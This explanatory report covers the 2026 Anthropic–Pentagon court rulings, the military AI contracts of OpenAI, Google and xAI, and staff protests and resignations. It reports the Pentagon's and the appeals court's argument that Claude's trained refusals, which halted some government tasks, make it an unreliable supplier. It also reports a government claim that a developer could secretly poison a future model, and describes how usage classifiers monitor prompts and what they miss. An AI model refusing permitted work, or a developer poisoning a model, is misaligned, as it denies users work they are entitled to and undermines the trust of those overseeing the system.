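Lin also found that Section 3252, the law Hegseth had used, did not fit Anthropic. Congress passed it after senators worried in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

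The technical evidence favoured Anthropic too. Michael first warned that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and told the appeals court that there was no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It instead cited the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

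This new argument weakened the government's case in another way. In February, Hegseth had offered Anthropic a deal on the Pentagon's terms, but accepting it would not have removed the risk if the company might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said.

Lin also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth made the legally required statement that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of milder measures. The government also admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

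She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. But in her view, the Pentagon could not treat national security as "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use.

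The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. Katsas relied on the restrictions trained into the model, the times they had stopped government tasks, and the dispute over the overseas operation. Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

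This danger exists even without a kill switch, since a model that nobody can reach from outside may still refuse an order because of its training. The evidence that refuted Michael's original warning did not fully answer the majority's concern. Testing partly addresses it, but no set of tests can cover every request a soldier might make. However, Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to almost any AI company in a dispute with the Pentagon.

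The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority also stated who should weigh the risks of new military technology: "it is the President and the Secretary of War" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

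Henderson disagreed about what the 2018 law covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did" meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but this must be a slip for "did not", since she was dissenting from a ruling that it did. At the hearing in May she had already called the Pentagon's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), while Katsas and Rao worried about relying on an unpredictable "black box".

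### Why the courts disagreed

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, proposed in 2010 | Supply chain law of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, it stated its limits openly and gave no sign of planning sabotage | Yes, its restrictions could stop Claude from working as needed |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
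| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| What else was at issue? | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Nothing beyond the exclusion under the 2018 law |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One refers to an "adversary", which is a hard label to apply to an American company with a top secret clearance. The 2018 law refers to a "person", a legal term that includes companies. It also allows the Pentagon to give notice after it acts if the need is urgent, and a government lawyer told the judges in May that the department had been forced to move quickly.

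But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same events, and there is evidence for both. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February as the penalty for refusing the contract term, two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the majority's conclusion. Trump's ban also covered agencies that do no military work, and Hegseth's order covered business unconnected with defence. Neither was needed to protect the Pentagon's computers, which supports Lin's conclusion. She had to explain these wider measures, while the appeals court was reviewing a narrower one that looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

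The majority's weakest point is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The 2018 law, like the older one, requires the government to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of software from other suppliers, and the Pentagon had in fact received Claude largely through partners such as Palantir. But the Pentagon could also have banned Claude in those suppliers' contracts without declaring Anthropic a threat to national security.

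Some lawyers think the majority stretched the law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while the legislative record points to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, criticised the wider definition and the uncertainty it creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA had supported Anthropic in court.

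### What was in force in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law still stood, so the Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Lin's judgment blocked the other designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Companies could therefore sell to the Pentagon and still use Claude for other customers.

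On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. By 20 November, the two sides had not settled and the court had not decided on the request. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

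### What refusal cost and changed

Anthropic lost most of its classified military work. In September the Pentagon said 90 percent of its classified AI work had left the company, though it had an interest in showing that it could manage without Claude. If the figure is right, moving that work took about six months, and a tenth had not moved when the original 180-day deadline ran out on 1 September. The Pentagon had alternatives because Anthropic's rivals accepted its "lawful use" terms, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break.

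The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company, many of them worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By September it was telling the appeals court that the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic had reason to give high figures because it was suing over the losses, and the government pointed out that its revenue had kept growing. Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March.

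Anthropic still attracted investors. On 19 November it sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record, and AP reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic could afford to lose that, provided the courts protected its business with other customers. A drone company with one government as its main customer would have been in a far weaker position.

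The administration evidently still wanted Anthropic's best technology, at least for defending computer networks. In April, Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for finding and fixing security flaws, and Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

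Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being sold for the two uses it opposed, but it did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with other models. To that extent, the replaceability argument was correct. The refusal also established no general rule. Hegseth's order to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract remained, and the September ruling gave other suppliers a new reason to accept one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

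It did force the government to defend its position in public. Without the lawsuits, the emails and Michael's memorandum would probably have stayed secret, and the Pentagon would not have had to explain what it meant by a supplier it could not trust. In court, its lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's most sweeping threat. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the older law's designation would not stop contractors from using it as a general tool to write military software. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and others signed open letters, although their own employers were competing for the work it had lost.

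## What OpenAI, Google and others agreed to in 2026

Between February and May 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and five other American companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on its classified networks for lawful purposes, terms that Anthropic had refused. The companies' contracts differed. OpenAI obtained some written limits and says it still controls the filters on its models. Google's limits are worded as recommendations, and Google must help change its filters if the government asks. No limits in xAI's contract have been made public.

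### What the clause allows

In a January memorandum, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs any use of force, not a higher one of its own. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this requirement as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as its contract terms.

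A supplier that accepts the clause can no longer forbid a lawful use just because it thinks the law is too loose. The law is loose on both subjects that worried Anthropic, autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that government agencies may buy personal data in bulk from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

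The clause also leaves the government to decide what "lawful" means, at least at first. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that a supplier who disagrees may not get a ruling until months or years after the disputed use. The government's reading can be surprising. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use*, intelligence officials say they have "collected" data only when they search a database, not when they build one.

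No law required the Pentagon to insist on the clause. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explained that contractors often restrict the government's use of their products, and that commercial software normally comes with the seller's usage policy. The 2025 contracts with the four AI companies were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside ordinary federal purchasing rules, so the two sides could negotiate their own terms.

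### OpenAI's deal and its revision

OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The next day it published extracts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". The company said the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

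The contract's limits are narrower than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. If senior officials approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, this clause would probably not keep OpenAI's model out of it. The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

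The original text on surveillance was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention data the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial information from data brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March Altman told staff the company should not have rushed the announcement. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

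Under the revised terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the Pentagon agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides had not signed the new terms when Axios reported them, but OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

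The revision was an improvement, because "shall not" creates an obligation and the text now names the practice Jain described. Tillipman still sees two problems. The sentence's opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", may tie the ban to the government's own reading of those laws, and the word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

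OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if the government later relaxes them. Tillipman found limited support for this in the published text, which cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. But that date appears in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The missing date could soon matter, because in June President Trump ordered an update of the directive.

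OpenAI relies more on technology than on these clauses. It runs the models in the cloud and says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around them. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, since a filter can stop a request at once. But the published text leaves unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon can also now threaten to end contracts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the June presidential memorandum directs officials to do so, as far as the law allows, when companies repeatedly act against its policies.

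OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but this would not undo what the Pentagon had already done and might not end its access to the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration was prepared to use its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

### Google's terms

Google reached its agreement in late April, after hundreds of employees urged it not to. Google has not published the contract, so the wording here comes from the news site The Information, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. In one sentence, the parties agree that the system is not meant for two purposes and "should not be used for" them. One is mass surveillance at home, and the other is autonomous weapons, including "target selection". The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight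 and control".

In some ways this sentence goes further than OpenAI's contract. It mentions choosing targets, and it is not limited to cases where existing rules require human control. But "should not" in a contract normally expresses a recommendation, and experts told Beatrice Nolan that the sentence places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the sentence does not discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises.

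The rest of the contract favours the government more clearly. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's contained no such guarantee. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, said that, on the available evidence, Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

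Both readings depend on incomplete texts. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances. OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish, whereas Google did not choose what The Information reported.

### xAI and the other suppliers

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February, citing a defence official, that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok model. It is unknown whether the contract contains other conditions.

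| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Binding limits | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent control of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | None known beyond the law | None known beyond the law |
| Stated only as intention | Public red lines, which are broader than the published clauses | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Nothing public |
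| Who can change the filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which must help change them at the government's request | Unknown |
| Can the supplier veto a lawful use? | No such right in the published text, though its filters might block one | No | No sign of such a right |

In May, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight suppliers that had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the AI start-up Reflection. Nolan reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's, but their contracts are not public either.

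With so many suppliers, a limit in one contract may not apply everywhere the model is used. Tillipman notes that when a model reaches the armed forces inside another company's software, a separate agreement between that company and the model's developer may govern its use.

The companies can still decide which projects to join. In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets, while xAI bid to write the drone software itself. These choices may affect what an engineer works on more than the contract clauses do.

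### An analyst asks for a ranked list of targets

Suppose an analyst gives a model intelligence reports on 40 buildings in a foreign country and asks it to rank the buildings as possible targets. A commander will review the list and decide which to attack.

OpenAI's contract allows this if the operation is lawful. The model is not directing a weapon or taking over the commander's decision. The surveillance clause protects Americans, so it does not apply. Only OpenAI's filters could stop the request, and the company would have to decide whether they should.

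Google's contract also allows the request to rank buildings. Ranking them is arguably part of "target selection", but the commander provides human oversight. If Google's filters blocked the request, the government could ask for a change and Google would have to help. Under xAI's known terms, the request only has to be lawful. Even Anthropic's two limits would have allowed it.

The contracts differ more if the software sends the list straight to armed drones without human review. Anthropic's limit would have forbidden this. OpenAI's contract would forbid it only if the law or Pentagon policy required human control of that weapon. Google's would advise against it, and xAI's would allow it if it was lawful. If the analyst instead asked for a ranking of American protesters based on purchased location data, OpenAI's revised clause would forbid the request, while Google's contract would at most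 discourage it.

The first version is closest to current practice. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that American forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has reportedly used AI there to recommend targets, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal.

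That is an average of one target every three minutes. Many people could have worked on different targets at once, so the average can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on each. But none of the published terms specify how much time or independent evidence a commander needs for the review to count as "appropriate" oversight.

### The request for models that rarely refuse

In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

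OpenAI said this was an early draft. It also said that it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had removed it. The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. In the contract of 27 February, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out.

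OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for such models, but the records do not establish whether OpenAI ever agreed. A separate document shows that OpenAI accepted a version of the amended contract on 6 February, though that version may not have contained the disputed phrase.

A request for "minimal refusal" can have a legitimate purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. An analyst with a lawful assignment could not use a model like that, and unexpected refusals were one of the Pentagon's more reasonable complaints about Claude. The danger depends on which refusals are removed. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. OpenAI says it supplies no models with the "guardrails off", but a model can have some guardrails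 and still refuse very little.

### What engineers can see and control

Most engineers who improve a model have no security clearance, so they cannot see what soldiers ask it on a classified network. Anthropic could not see this either. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, Biddle reported.

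OpenAI says it can do better because it runs its models in the cloud, where it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines. Its tools include classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers for forbidden uses. Some of this checking has to be automated, because more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, far more than any team could read.

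But a classifier processes the text of a request, not how the answer is later used. An analyst might ask which of 40 buildings has the most radio traffic, without mentioning an attack. The classifier would probably not flag the request, and OpenAI might never learn that a commander used the answer to choose a target.

OpenAI also has engineers with security clearances who work with the armed forces. Biddle found that its February contract lets them work in "warfighting support settings", including the military commands that run operations. These engineers may know much about how soldiers use the model, but secrecy rules would prevent them from telling most of their colleagues. An engineer without a clearance who wants to know whether an improvement helped someone choose targets must therefore trust the company, whose executives may not know.

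The contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders cannot tell who may inspect what. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that the two companies are subject to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI's strongest technical argument is that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. This is largely true of small drones. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were too large and too slow to put on one. A model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, would fill 200 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than the cheap computers in attack drones have. A drone following a truck at 30 frames a second has to process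 each picture in about 33 milliseconds. If a language model took three seconds to answer, a truck travelling at 80 km/h would have moved 67 metres. Running the model in a data centre would solve the memory problem, but the drone would need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

But some of an autonomous weapon's software can run outside the weapon. A model in a data centre could choose a building and send the coordinates to a drone before launch. If nobody reviewed that choice, the model and drone together would have selected and attacked a target without human intervention. Cloud deployment therefore prevents OpenAI's models from steering a weapon in its final approach, but not from selecting its target. The DeepMind researcher was more worried about the future, because companies that accept "all lawful purposes" now may find it hard to tighten the terms once their models are more capable.

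### Why the companies accepted

OpenAI wrote that the armed forces "absolutely" need strong AI models as America's potential adversaries adopt the technology, and that AI companies must work with the democratic process. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". This is close to Hegseth's argument against Anthropic.

OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It may be right about enforcement, because it says it can monitor how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic could not do. But Anthropic's terms ruled out some lawful uses that OpenAI's permit, so OpenAI may be better able to enforce a weaker set of limits.

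Another reason OpenAI gave was that it wanted to ease the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer its rivals the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. Hegseth signed the designation anyway, and by then the Pentagon had another supplier and so less need to compromise with Anthropic.

Google said giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "represents a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces. Nolan noted that Google could also cite the legal and business risks of refusing, which Anthropic's case had made obvious. xAI did not comment on its contract when The Intercept asked.

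Altman also used a form of the replaceability argument, telling staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." The Pentagon did have an alternative, since xAI had already signed. But it agreed to stronger surveillance terms within days of OpenAI's announcement, so a supplier willing to sign could win some concessions. Google negotiated two months later with OpenAI's published wording as a precedent, but apparently got less.

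## Letters, resignations and union organising in 2026

Two open letters by staff at Google and OpenAI against the Pentagon's demands each collected about a thousand signatures in 2026, but both companies signed contracts anyway. A few employees resigned, including OpenAI's head of robotics, and in November two unions applied for legal recognition at Google DeepMind in Britain. In 2018, Google had given up Project Maven less than two months after a letter with more than 3,000 signatures became public.

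### The letters

| Date in 2026 | Who signed | What they asked for | Signatures | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Google AI staff, writing to chief scientist Jeff Dean | No surveillance of Americans, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight | More than 100, then about 250 | Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Google signed in April |
| Late February | Google and OpenAI staff ("We Will Not Be Divided") | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | More than 200 on 27 February, 787 by early March, later almost 1,000 | OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, and Google signed in April |
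| About the same time | Worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose contracts with immigration agencies | Organisations, not individuals | All three companies had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by May |
| 27 April | Google staff, writing to chief executive Sundar Pichai | Refuse classified military work | About 600, then about 1,000 by 4 May | Google signed at almost the same time |

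"We Will Not Be Divided" grew quickly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, about half of whom gave their names. By early March, 691 people from Google and 96 from OpenAI had signed, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand.

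The signers were trying to solve a coordination problem. A company that refuses alone may lose the work to a rival, but if every company refuses, the Pentagon must accept limits or do without the best models. The signers accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." But their letter could only show employees where other employees stood. A joint refusal would have required Pichai and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to trust each other, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

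According to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, No Tech For Apartheid published the worker groups' statement, whose signatories included the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and the Communications Workers of America. The groups also called for a federal law restricting the use of AI for violence and mass surveillance. In another letter, founders, engineers and investors across the industry defended Anthropic's right to refuse a change to its contract and asked the Pentagon to withdraw the supply chain risk designation.

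Google's staff wrote again in April, when news leaked that the company was close to a deal. They urged Pichai to refuse classified military AI work. "As people working on AI," they told him, they knew that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their demand went well beyond Anthropic's two limits, since Anthropic had itself supplied classified networks. It was also easier to check than a limit on how soldiers use a model.

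### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, signed the April letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had spent the previous two months on a different plan, which he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He began with immigration enforcement rather than weapons. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner then learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, he broadened his campaign to cover that demand.

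Turner doubted that petitions or sit-ins would work, because Google had learned to withstand them. He thought the company would not mind losing 100 ordinary research engineers, since an AI laboratory depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. If ten of those people threatened to leave together, Google might break up the group by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. He thought one sufficiently important person could act without relying on a group to hold together.

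Turner chose Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who helped lead work on its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed the pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised the petition, which had about 250 signatures, to show Dean that he had support. He also encouraged Dean to sign a court brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it in March. Turner recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind staff who signed the brief.

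The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the signatures on the brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. They remembered that the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 after the Maven protest and worried that it might do so again. That worry may have led the Pentagon to insist on a clause denying Google any veto, though there is no direct evidence of that.

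Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body would review contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. Delays would be capped at ten days. The company could overrule the reviewers, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. Experts in military and surveillance law gave him feedback, and one called the proposal "actually pretty good".

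Nobody in charge adopted Turner's proposal. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. In April, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their own staff, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers had assured him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. At 11:45 one night, he learned from a Signal group chat that Google had accepted one.

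Turner found little help outside the company. By Turner's account, the AI researcher Stuart Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at a conference in Paris in February, and the organisers promised to poll their members on a public statement. They never held the poll or issued a statement. One reason they gave Turner was that Anthropic had already stood firm.

Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal. He infers from the lack of binding limits in Google's contract that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is weak, because Dean could have made the threat without success, and Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected such limits. Turner thinks Google could then have walked away, and that a second refusal after Anthropic's would have emboldened the rest of the industry.

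Dean left Google in August. Turner writes that Pichai tried to keep him, which supports the theory that a few people still had leverage. But Turner also writes that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. Hassabis handed over his day-to-day duties at DeepMind in August too, telling staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

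### The people who resigned

Caitlin Kalinowski had led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work since November 2024. She announced her resignation on 7 March, eight days after the company announced its Pentagon deal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). "AI has an important role in national security," she wrote in posts quoted by Michigan Public (2026), but she said surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got." She expressed respect for Altman but said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", which she called a governance concern, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

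Five days earlier, Altman had largely conceded her point about haste, telling staff that OpenAI should not have rushed. The revised contract restricted surveillance more clearly, but it resolved her two objections only in part. It did not require a judge's approval for surveillance, and it still required human control of weapons only where existing rules did.

René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, resigned in June after almost a decade. "Management has lost its moral compass," he wrote. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's growing ties to the US military and its retreat from earlier environmental and ethical commitments. His job had little to do with putting Gemini on classified networks. Unlike the DeepMind staff, who worried mainly about how armed forces would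 use their own work, he objected to how the company had changed.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. He said he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the Pentagon deal, but that he could no longer work after it did. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argued that colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge should explain how staying was consistent with it, say openly that they no longer held to it, or resign. By then he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer.

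Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI to route power through electrical grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Biddle reported that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal and used up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, saying she could not stay at a company that would help kill people or make it easier "to escalate the brutality of war."

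In her farewell letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human". She also rejected the usual defence of general-purpose AI, that its benefits outweigh its military uses. She could imagine a world where AI cut waste and helped to decarbonise power grids, she wrote, "But it's not this world". She thought racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society would do more harm than good, an objection that no change to the Pentagon contract could have met.

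Others also left. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that two researchers had left that month and cited a BBC report that more staff had left or were preparing to leave. Still, the known resignations are few for a company of Google's size.

Some of the angriest critics stayed in their jobs. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, posted in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). He was still at DeepMind when Turner published his essay. Critics who stay can continue to argue and organise, but they also continue to improve the models that the Pentagon uses. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that there had long been pride in "doing AI for good" and that "suddenly, the things I've pushed to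 improve" might harm people.

### Staff who favoured military work

Employees who wanted these contracts have left almost no public record. The number of signatures on the April letter is a poor measure of support for the contracts. More than 99% of Google's staff did not sign, but the DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter and many did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them.

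Executives made most of the case for military work. According to Turner, Hassabis said that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Turner replied that Google could do this and still refuse some uses, even if democracies need autonomous weapons to survive. He is right that working with an elected government does not require accepting every lawful use. But by April the Pentagon had ordered its officials to insist on terms that allowed any lawful use, so Google was not free to set its own terms.

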